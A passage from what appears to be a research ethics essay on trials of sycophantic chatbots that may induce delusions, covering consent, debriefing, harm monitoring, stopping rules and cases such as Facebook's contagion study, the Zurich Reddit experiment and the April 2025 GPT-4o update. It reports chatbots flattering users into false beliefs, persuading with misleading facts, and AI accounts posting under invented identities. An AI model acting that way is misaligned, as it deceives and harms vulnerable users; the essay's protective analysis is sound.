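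Asking participants every week whether they still want to take part is sensible but won't solve this problem, because someone who is enjoying her delusion will say yes. US law also allows a legally authorised representative to consent for someone who can't. In this trial, a representative should never use that power to keep a participant enrolled. The exposure offers her no benefit, so it should end once she can no longer judge it for herself.

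While she is well and before the trial starts, a participant could agree that if a clinician thinks she is losing touch with reality, the team may cut off her access to the chatbot and call a person she has named, even if she objects at the time. That person should also agree to the role and know what changes to look for. She should decide in advance what the team may disclose, because her transcripts may include things she has never told anyone.

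To prevent abuse, such an agreement can allow the team to end a participant's exposure over her objection, but never to continue it, and it cannot authorise treatment. If she withdraws permission to call her contact, the team should stop the exposure and have a clinician speak to her. The team should respect her decision about the contact unless she seems to be in serious danger, in which case the usual emergency rules apply.

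### Whether debriefing repairs the belief

Researchers who mislead people usually rely on debriefing to undo the effect, but undoing it is harder than it sounds. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes the American Psychological Association's 1982 rule, which required investigators to explain the study and try "to remove any misconceptions that may have arisen".

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They gave each student a made-up score, then explained that it had nothing to do with her answers. Students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than students who had received low ones. A likely reason is that they had already explained the score to themselves, perhaps by remembering how well they understood other people, and still believed the explanation after learning that the score was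 made up. In a second experiment, a fuller debriefing that also described how false impressions can persist mostly removed the students' mistaken views of themselves.

The experiments by Costello and colleagues are more encouraging. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The consent form said that information in the study might not be accurate. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average among the people who heard the case for it.

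These participants then had a two-stage debriefing. First, they read that the chatbot might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a new chatbot that had the whole transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and it rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

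The two sets of results are compatible because the debriefings differed. The students in 1975 learned that their score was meaningless but were given no real score to replace it. Costello's participants received specific evidence against the theory itself. They also had less personal stake in the belief, since a theory about chemtrails isn't about the believer's own talents. The beliefs in the chatbot case reports are often about the user's special insight, her discovery or her bond with the chatbot, so in this respect they are closer to the students' beliefs about their own ability.

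Some effects may also have survived Costello's correction. When the chatbot argued for one conspiracy theory, it increased people's belief in others it had not mentioned. The researchers measured this spillover, and the rise in trust in AI, before the debriefing but not after it. The figure for belief after the correction is an average, so a few people may have remained convinced. Others may have reported less belief because they had just been told the right answer.

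A correction that works minutes after one conversation may not work after weeks of exposure. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about five minutes. Over four weeks, a participant could develop her own arguments for a belief, tell her family about it, and spend money or leave a job because of it. Giving up the belief would then mean admitting that these were mistakes. Costello's team also chose people who were unsure, whereas someone who is deluded may explain the correction away.

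A fact-checker may also find little to correct, so a claim-by-claim rebuttal would miss much of what misled people. The reply that Ms. A was "at the edge of something" contained no claim that anyone could look up. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by selecting true facts that gave a false impression.

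Debriefing after a long trial should therefore show participants how the chatbot influenced them, as well as what it got wrong. The team could show a participant how the default chatbot would have answered some of her messages. It could also give the agreeable chatbot the opposite of her belief and let her see it approve of that too. A clinician should lead the session, because a participant whose trust in chatbots has grown should not have to rely on another one for the truth. Relias Media's *Deceiving subjects* advises researchers to check that people really understand a deception, even if they say they do. The clinician could check this by asking the participant which of her ideas she now doubts, and why.

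Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024) tells researchers to explain a deception preferably when the participant finishes, and no later than the end of data collection. In a trial with six months of follow-up, that deadline would let the team leave someone with a false belief for half a year. Researchers should instead debrief each participant as soon as her exposure ends. Everyone knew about the agreeable chatbot from the start, so early debriefings would reveal little that could spoil the trial for people still taking part.

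### Finding out whether the repair lasts

A mild change in opinion may fade even if nobody corrects it. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's arguments for social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine. This is reassuring about average opinions on an impersonal subject, but a single survey at the end of a trial can miss more than a month of lingering influence. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after their main experiment ended, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. A trial that might cause delusions should follow up with participants whatever the average result, because rare harms may not show up in an average.

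The team should measure belief before the exposure, at the end of it and just after the debriefing, then again after a week, a month, three months and six months. It should follow both arms on the same schedule, because people's beliefs also change for reasons unrelated to the experiment. If the two arms match after the debriefing but differ again a month later, the correction has worn off.

Interviewers should ask about more than whether participants agree with a statement, because someone may say that the chatbot misled her and still spend her evenings on the discovery it praised. They should ask how sure she is of the idea, how much time and money she spends on it, and whether she has discussed it with another chatbot. Interviewers should not know which arm of the experiment she was in. With her permission, they should also ask the contact she named, who may notice things she does not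 mention.

With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms would be about 0.09 standard deviations, so if the measured difference at six months were zero, the team could rule out all but a very small average effect. It could say much less about rare cases and almost nothing about participants it had lost touch with, so it should keep trying to reach those participants, through the contacts they named if necessary.

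## Watching for harm and deciding when to stop

To limit harm, the team has to watch participants while they are still using the chatbot, not just at follow-up, and decide in advance when to stop. A clinician can stop one person's exposure because of a single worrying conversation, but deciding whether to stop a whole trial usually requires comparing the arms. In a test on millions of users, software may have to switch off a version before anyone has looked at the results.

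### Warning signs in one person

The first signs of harm may appear in how a participant behaves more than in what they write. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows to the chatbot, and notes that these can appear when no message is overtly unsafe. Hudon and Stip add long, solitary and night-time use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* advises clinicians to ask whether someone's use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress.

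Usage records can show some warning signs without a questionnaire. If a participant sends a message at 3 a.m. and another at 7 a.m., she has slept for at most four hours in between. Software can also track changes since her first week, such as in how long she chats and how often she returns to the same idea. These measures work even if she no longer notices that anything is wrong. But they miss drug use, stress and conversations with other chatbots, so the team still needs the short questions before each session and the weekly questions about conviction.

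Software can also check what the messages contain. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues had a language model look for 16 behaviours associated with delusional spirals, using prompts they had validated. A trial could run a similar check on live conversations. But in the agreeable arm, the chatbot's flattery would constantly trigger it. The participant's messages are more informative, especially if she stops asking whether an idea is true and starts making plans based on it.

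### Who reads the conversations

The closest model for monitoring a large trial is a study of a therapy chatbot. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 125 adults with anxiety or depression to use the chatbot for about an hour a week over two weeks. Software scanned the conversations in real time for signs that someone might harm themselves or others, or be harmed. It flagged ten people (8%). A clinician reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours and found that none met the study's threshold for a phone call. Some of the people flagged for self-harm had mentioned death in another context, such as the loss of a relative.

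At the same rate, the four-week protocol with 2,000 participants would produce about 320 alerts, or 11 a day. The real number would probably be higher, because its participants would chat every day and the software would also look for delusions. A few clinicians could handle that many, but they would need to work nights and weekends.

Staff in a therapy trial can also correct the chatbot. C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that in a four-week trial of Therabot, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. A team studying agreeableness cannot correct every flattering reply, because those replies are what it is testing, so it should list in advance the replies it will not allow in any arm, such as encouragement to stop taking medication or to hide something from the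 researchers.

In a small study, people can watch every session. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this at KAIST, a South Korean university, for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans look down on, to try to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. Before the study, they gave applicants a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. They turned away seven who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep, and told them where to find counselling.

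Each participant spent 45 minutes on the task over a video link, while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Afterwards they had a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing. Participants' distress rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Five of the 20 reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended further support. One of these five had a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them.

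Only one participant asked to stop early, and 14 said the session was too short. A participant's willingness to continue is therefore poor evidence that she is fine. Nobody reported lasting distress, but Kim and colleagues did not follow participants over the long term. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much their safeguards helped. They acknowledge that watching by hand was feasible mainly because the study was small. If 2,000 people chatted for 20 minutes a day over four weeks, staff would have to watch almost 19,000 hours of conversation.

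### From a pause to withdrawal

The team should decide before the trial how to respond to each warning sign, so that nobody has to improvise at night. The table gives a possible starting point.

| What the team sees | What it does | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five hours between the last message at night and the first in the morning, or twice her usual chat time | Postpones the next session and asks about sleep, drugs and stress | Before the next session |
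| The same signs for three days, or a rise of two points on a five-point scale of conviction | Pauses the chatbot while a clinician reads the transcript and calls her | Within a day |
| A new false belief that she is acting on, for instance by spending her savings | Ends her exposure and has a clinician assess her | The same day |
| Signs of psychosis or mania, or danger to herself or someone else | Ends her exposure and calls her, then her named contact or the emergency services if needed | At once |

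Nobody has tested these thresholds. The team should try them first on people who use the default chatbot, to learn how often healthy people reach them.

Ending access without warning could make things worse for a participant who is attached to the chatbot or believes that it is conscious. If it is safe to wait an hour, a clinician should phone her first and remind her that she agreed before the trial that this might happen. In a mild case, the team could move her to the default version for a few days before ending her access. A participant who is acutely ill should lose access immediately.

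The participant may open another chatbot the same evening, so the clinician has to discuss the use of other chatbots with her. Shah and Morrin suggest a "digital safety care plan", in which patient and clinician agree to restrict chatbot use during acute psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* also recommends restoring sleep, reducing drug use and strengthening contact with other people.

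The team should keep following participants whose exposure it has ended, since they may be the people the trial harmed. Pauses, like postponed sessions, can make the agreeable chatbot look safer in the trial than it would be for unsupervised users. The team should therefore count pauses and withdrawals in each arm as outcomes.

### The monitoring board

A monitoring board sees the results for each arm as they come in, so it can tell whether the agreeable arm is doing worse than the other. A clinician who sees one participant at a time cannot make that comparison, and the ethics committee usually sees only combined figures. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, explains how monitoring boards work. If six people have become ill, the board may learn that all six were in the agreeable arm. If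 both arms were equally risky, that would happen only 1.6% of the time.

The FDA strongly recommends a monitoring board when participants risk serious illness or death. Its members should include clinicians and a statistician, and perhaps an ethicist if the risks are unusually high. They should have no role in running the trial and no financial tie to its sponsor beyond their fee. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. Many psychiatrists who know the chatbot cases have already published opinions about them, so it may be easier to recruit specialists in early psychosis who have not.

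Before anyone enrols, the board should agree on a written charter that sets out when it will meet, what data it will see and what it can recommend. It can recommend stopping the trial, lowering the dose, tightening the screening or giving participants a new warning. The sponsor makes the final decision. If participants aren't expected to benefit from the trial, the sponsor should promise in advance to follow any recommendation to stop.

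Boards are hard to use in short trials. If all 2,000 people start on the same day, a meeting in the fourth week comes too late to protect them. The FDA suggests building in pauses, for example before raising the dose. A chatbot team could start with 100 people, follow them for a month after exposure, and let the board decide whether the next 100 may begin.

The team also needs to define a serious event. The definition could start with the criteria from the Yale ketamine review, such as death or a hospital stay, and add any episode of psychosis or mania, suicide attempts, violence, and dangerous acts based on a false belief, such as stopping a prescribed drug. The FDA advises that a separate panel decide whether an event meets the definition, without knowing who is in which arm. In this trial, the panel should read only the participant's messages, because the chatbot's flattery would reveal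 the arm.

Reporting deadlines from medicine are too slow for these experiments. The sponsor of a medical device trial has ten working days, half the length of the four-week protocol, to report its evaluation of an unexpected harmful effect to the ethics committees. The FDA does tell sponsors to act as quickly as possible on an imminent hazard. A chatbot team should tell the board and the ethics committee about a serious event within 24 hours and send a fuller account within a week.

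### A limit for mild events

For milder harms, the board can set a limit on the number of events. Suppose a mild event is a false belief that is firm enough for a clinician to pause the exposure but fades within a week and does no serious damage. The board decides to tolerate this in 1% of participants. More than 1% may have such an event by chance even if the true rate is no higher, so the board stops the trial only when the count would be surprising at a true rate of 1%.

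If each of *n* people has a 1% chance of an event, the probability of at least *k* events is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(*n*−*i*) for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. The board stops the experiment when the number of events reaches the smallest *k* for which this probability is below 2.5%. Among 100 people, three or more events would occur 7.9% of the time and four or more 1.8% of the time, so the limit is four. The limit is six events among 200 people and 11 among 500.

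Choosing what rate of harm to tolerate is an ethical decision, not a statistical one. In one example, *Toxicity Monitoring Rule for a Two-Cohort Phase II Clinical Trial* (2026) treats toxic effects in up to 20% of patients as acceptable. Patients might accept that risk for a drug that could help them, but a chatbot trial offers participants no prospect of such a benefit.

The 2.5% false-alarm rate is also a choice, and it may protect the trial more than the participants. If the true rate of events were 3%, the first 100 people would reach the limit only 35% of the time. With 500 people the chance is almost 90%, but by then about 15 of them would have had an event. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. A false alarm here would mean lost time and knowledge, but no participant would lose a treatment. The board could reasonably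 accept a 10% false-alarm rate, which would lower the limits to three, five and nine events. The chance of catching a 3% event rate among the first 100 people would then rise to 58%.

### Why looking often raises false alarms

These percentages apply only if the board checks the count once. Each additional check is another opportunity for the count to exceed the limit by chance. If the board applies the 2.5% limits after 100, 200 and 500 people, the overall probability of a false alarm is about 3.7%. If it checks after every participant from the 100th to the 500th, the probability is about 7%.

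The same thing happens when researchers compare two arms. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them more than 8% of the time with two looks at the data and 11% with four. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), someone who keeps testing until a result is significant is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

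Group-sequential methods correct for this by fixing the schedule of analyses in advance and dividing the permitted risk of a false positive among them. *To continue or not to continue* is the protocol for a trial that compares staying on antipsychotic medication with reducing or stopping it after a first psychotic episode. An independent statistician will carry out the first two of its three planned analyses, after one and three years. A difference will count as significant only if its *p* value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the two approaches were equally good) is below 0.0021 at the first analysis, 0.0105 at the second and 0.025 at the last.

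This pattern makes early stopping very hard, which is sensible when researchers want to avoid announcing a benefit too soon but less suitable when they are watching for harm. With a threshold of 0.0021, the board in the example would need to see six events among the first 100 people before stopping, instead of four. To keep the protection for early participants, it could leave the first limit at four and raise the later ones from six and 11 to seven and 12. The overall probability of a false alarm would then be 2.4%.

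Anytime-valid methods let the board check the results whenever it likes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains them as a form of betting. Suppose the board starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the event rate is 3% rather than 1%. It multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01, or 3, for each participant who has an event, and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for each participant who doesn't. If the true rate is 1%, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is then at most one in 40, or 2.5%, however often the board checks.

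| Participants | Events expected at a 1% rate | Limit for a single look | Limits for three planned looks | Limit when checking after every participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 500 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Checking at any time raises the stopping threshold by an event or two at most of these points, but it lets the board react to an early cluster. Four events among the first 38 people would stop the trial at once, whereas a board with planned looks would wait for the 100th person. A small trial that enrols people in batches can use planned looks, but continuous checking is more useful when people join every day.

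### When one event is enough

None of these limits should apply to psychosis. Under the rule for mild events, the trial could continue even if three of the first 100 participants became psychotic. A rate of 1% over four weeks would be almost 500 times the normal rate of first episodes.

One serious event should pause the whole trial. Among the 1,000 people in the agreeable arm, the expected number of first psychotic episodes over four weeks is 0.02, so there is about a 2% chance of seeing even one by coincidence. A single case is about as surprising as four mild events among 100 people, and far more harmful.

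A pause does not mean that the chatbot caused the illness. The FDA distinguishes events that suggest a drug is the cause even when they happen once, such as a rare blood disorder, from events that would sometimes happen without the drug, such as heart attacks in older people. Psychosis is the second kind of event, and Ms. A's case shows how hard it is to determine the cause in one person.

During the pause, the team should stop enrolling people, move everyone in the agreeable arm to the default version, and call anyone with recent warning signs. The board can find out which arm the affected person was in and read the transcript. If the person had the default chatbot, or if the illness clearly began before the trial, the trial might resume. If the cause remains uncertain, the trial should resume only with a lower dose or better protection.

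This rule would not work in a test on five million people. About 51 of them would have a first episode in two weeks even without the test, so the company would have to pause the test several times a day if it learned of them all.

### Switching a version off automatically

Technology companies already use software to stop tests that go wrong. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix gives a new version of its app to a small random group and continuously compares it with the old one, using an anytime-valid method. In one test, the software detected a drop in successful video starts after 11 seconds. In another, it detected longer loading times after 65 seconds. The previous method would have taken half an hour or more.

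Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of loading times because a new version can make loading much slower for a few people without changing the average. A chatbot company should do the same with measures such as time spent chatting at night, since the few heaviest users may be in the most danger.

Microsoft grades the alerts in its A/B tests by severity, and the most urgent ones shut down some experiments automatically. It also adjusts for the number of statistical tests it runs, since when software checks thousands of measures, some will look alarming by chance.

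A chatbot company could set similar limits on the share of users whose conversations a detector flags for signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the detector flags 0.07% of users a week, matching OpenAI's estimate, or about 500 a day among five million users. If the new version raised that to 600 a day, the difference between its users and an equally large group on the old version would be about three times the usual random variation. The company could detect the increase within a day or two and return everyone to the old version, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic update of April 2025.

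Such a limit depends on flagged messages, which are only a rough sign of illness. A more agreeable chatbot might encourage people to write more dramatically without making them ill, or make them ill in ways the detector misses. Lindon and colleagues also note that slow, rare events take longer to test. Doctors may not diagnose a psychosis for months, so a diagnosis cannot trigger an automatic limit, and a lack of alerts is no evidence that a version is safe.

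### What monitoring will miss

Detectors miss cases even under favourable conditions. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 100 fictional therapy conversations written by licensed clinicians. It found every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts. It missed at least one problem in 16 of the 100 conversations.

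The software in Graupensperger's study looked for eight problems, but delusion was not one of them, and the conversations had at most about 60 turns. A real spiral may be much longer and contain no sentence that is alarming by itself. The study's clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations, so their results do not show how many the software missed. A clinician should therefore also read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag. If she reads 300 and finds no problems, then by the rule of three, the software is probably missing problems in fewer than 1% of unflagged conversations.

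*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a therapy chatbot for students, set up to alert staff to any mention of self-harm or abuse. The chatbot raised no alerts, and no participant reported feeling worse. This could mean nothing went wrong, but someone who is losing insight may not notice that they are getting worse. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that patients sometimes tell a doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

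A stopping rule can also miss harm that appears late. Suppose 200 people have started the trial, but only 100 have been in it long enough for a false belief to develop. If the board applies the limit for 200, it will be too lenient, because half of the participants have had little time to have an event. The board should count only people it has observed for the full period, but still act on any early events in the others. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops more efficient methods for this problem.

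Some harm may appear only after participants stop using the chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot with 160 people, with no follow-up afterwards. In a trial that might cause delusions, the board should keep working until the six-month follow-up ends, so that it can still warn earlier participants if a later one becomes ill.

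### Reading private conversations

The team should ask for separate consent to monitoring, because participants who agree to use a chatbot for a study have not necessarily agreed to let strangers read what they tell it. The team should explain who reads the messages, whether software selects them, how quickly someone will respond and how long the messages will be kept. A participant may want a clinician to notice if she becomes ill but not want to appear in a dataset, so the team should ask again before using transcripts for research or sharing them.

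Someone who refuses monitoring should not join a trial that raises agreeableness, but she might still join a mild one such as the number game.

The team can limit the intrusion by having software scan everything and letting people read only flagged passages, the context around them and a random sample. The on-call clinician needs a way to identify participants, but the researchers analysing the data do not. Transcripts will also mention relatives and friends who never agreed to take part, so the team should remove their names before using the transcripts for research.

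Monitoring could also make the exposure weaker than ordinary use, because people who know that a clinician may read their messages may confide less in the chatbot. Secret monitoring would avoid this but, like a concealed trial, could make a participant's paranoid suspicions true. It is better to accept a weaker exposure and remind participants of the monitoring every week.

### When someone is in danger

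A team that reads participants' messages will sometimes learn that one of them is in danger. It then has a moral duty to act, because it knows about the danger and may have helped cause it. This duty applies in every arm of the experiment, even when the danger is unrelated to the chatbot. Legal duties to break confidentiality or warn a possible victim vary by location, so before enrolling anyone, the team needs legal advice for every place where participants live.

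Graupensperger and colleagues reserved phone calls for signs of acute or imminent risk. Researchers running a trial that might cause delusions should call sooner, because an unnecessary call is a small intrusion and a delusion may be harder to treat once someone has built her plans around it. The threshold for involving the emergency services should be higher, because police at the door could frighten someone who already feels watched. It is usually better to start by having the clinician reach the participant or her contact go to her home, if either can.

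A team that promises to respond within two hours needs staff on duty at night. If it cannot afford them, it should switch the chatbot off when the last clinician goes home. The trial would then miss the late-night conversations that feature in many of the case reports, but the team should not study those conversations if nobody is available to help.

The team may also be tempted to keep exposing a participant whose conviction is rising day by day, because the trial was designed to collect that data and another week might make the result clearer. The researchers who want that result should therefore have no say in whether her exposure continues. The on-call clinician should be able to end it without asking them, and should report to the monitoring board.

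## Experiments on users who were never asked

A participant can report a sleepless night or ask to stop only if she knows she is in an experiment. Companies constantly test changes on users of websites and apps, often without the users' knowledge, and academic researchers have sometimes done the same. The best-known dispute concerns Facebook, and the case closest to a chatbot trial is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more agreeable.

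### Facebook's News Feed experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users to see whether their friends' emotions affected their own. The News Feed already showed people only some of their friends' posts. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe two experiments run side by side. In one, software hid some posts containing a positive word from users' feeds, and in the other, it hid some containing a negative word. Each time a feed loaded, the software left out each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Users could still find the posts on their friends' pages. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random.

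The study measured the emotional content of what users then wrote. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. No effect was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. The average user wrote about 200 words, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people that week.

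The experiment may not have changed how anyone felt. In *In defense of Facebook*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni points out that someone who has just read about a death may hold back a cheerful post about the beach without being any sadder. But *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, the paper reporting the experiment, argues that effects this small matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Researchers who add up tiny effects across all users to show that a result is important should add up tiny harms the same way.

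Nobody told the users about the experiment. The paper says the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". It mentions only one selection criterion, that people used Facebook in English, so the experiment may have included severely depressed people.

### Why Cornell did not review it

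The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), required approval from the authors' ethics committee. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the conflicting statements about whether the study had that approval. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never users' data. Cornell's committee therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it did not need to review the study.

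This reasoning would be convincing if the Cornell researchers had joined after the experiment ended. But Cornell also said they took part in "initial discussions", and the paper lists all three authors as having designed the research. If Hancock and Guillory helped decide what users would see, they shared responsibility for the exposure even though Facebook carried it out.

Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper, told a journalist that the authors had reported approval from Cornell's committee. She understood that the committee had accepted the study because Facebook filters feeds all the time, and that it regarded the data as already existing. She decided not to second-guess the committee. Cornell, however, said that no review had been required.

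In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the editors had considered it appropriate to publish the paper. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

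Facebook was outside the rules, Cornell considered its researchers uninvolved, and the journal relied on Cornell. As a result, no independent committee weighed the risks before users were exposed. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the book *Bit by Bit*, says the dispute may have helped lead Facebook to create an internal ethical review process.

### What accepting the terms covers

The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) reported Facebook's position that anyone who accepts its terms of use agrees to any experiment the company runs. Those terms may protect a company legally, but users who accept them do not learn what a particular experiment will do or when it will start, and they cannot leave an experiment if they do not know about it.

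Facebook's terms may not even have mentioned research at the time. One reader told Yarkoni that Facebook added its research clause only after the experiment. In a second post, *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, Yarkoni replied that he had not known the terms had changed, but he thought an older clause about improving the service would probably be enough in court. Even if he is right about the law, a user could not tell from that clause that her friends' happy news might disappear for a week.

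A commenter on Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in scientific publishing, compared such experiments to a doctor secretly changing your medication and publishing the results. Signing the doctor's privacy policy does not permit this, even if the change is harmless.

The practical objection to asking for consent is that a large company runs thousands of tests, and nobody wants to read a form for each one. A general notice is reasonable for a test of button colours. Yarkoni, who has obtained waivers of consent for his own online studies, thinks many ethics committees would have granted Facebook one too. They might have, but Facebook would first have had to describe the risks to the committees.

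### False match scores and AI-written sympathy

A few weeks after the Facebook dispute began, Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, defended such tests by describing some of his own in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). OkCupid calculated how compatible two users were and showed them a percentage. To find out whether the number itself made people like each other, the company told some pairs with a 30% match that they were a 90% match. The false score led to more first messages and more conversations of at least four messages. OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad ones.

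Facebook had only hidden things from users, but OkCupid told its users something false about a decision that mattered to them. Rudder says the company gave users the correct percentage afterwards. In an interview, *It's Not OK Cupid*, he says more narrowly that everyone who sent a message under a false score was notified. If that was the rule, it left out anyone who saw a falsely low score and decided not to write, the group most likely to have missed a good match.

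Koko is a service on which people give one another emotional support. Gizmodo reported that its users could have OpenAI's GPT-3 draft a reply to someone seeking help, then edit, send or reject the draft. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, most people who had used Koko's services were adolescents, and critics objected that no ethics committee had reviewed the experiment.

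What the recipients knew is disputed. Morris's first posts suggested that people had learned of the AI only later. Gizmodo Australia reported that he then said Koko had explained the feature when people joined and had labelled the messages "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023), he also considered consent unnecessary because users had accepted the standard agreement. A label is better than concealment, but someone in distress who first learns of the AI from a label on the reply has had no chance to refuse it.

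### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked the most promising, and one of 34 accounts posted it after a random delay. In one version, a model first inferred the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that this model's instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

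The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments under invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed an archive of the comments and found that the accounts claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity in 43% of them.

Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one had gone to a university ethics committee. The committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers admitted breaking that rule. According to The Decoder, the moderators also complained that the team had started personalising its arguments without a further ethics review.

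The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the team's defence that they had checked every comment for harm, that the subject was important to society, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

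The claim that disclosure was unfeasible is too strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to conversations without learning whether their partner was a human or an AI. Velez and colleagues also tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to join a study, and set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges. Neither experiment fully reproduces an argument among strangers who think nobody is studying them, so the Zurich team would have lost some realism, but it could still have learned a good deal.

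The experiment also affected people who never received a reply. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether a forum built on honest argument can work once its members suspect one another of being bots. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such experiments with medical studies that deliberately infect volunteers, where researchers have to keep the infection from spreading to others. A participant in a chatbot trial can similarly pass a false belief on to her family.

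### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. Researchers studying delusions would want to vary sycophancy, though OpenAI was not running such a study. The company trains the model with several reward signals, which score its replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

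OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the evaluations and A/B test were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

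The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and got a reply full of praise.

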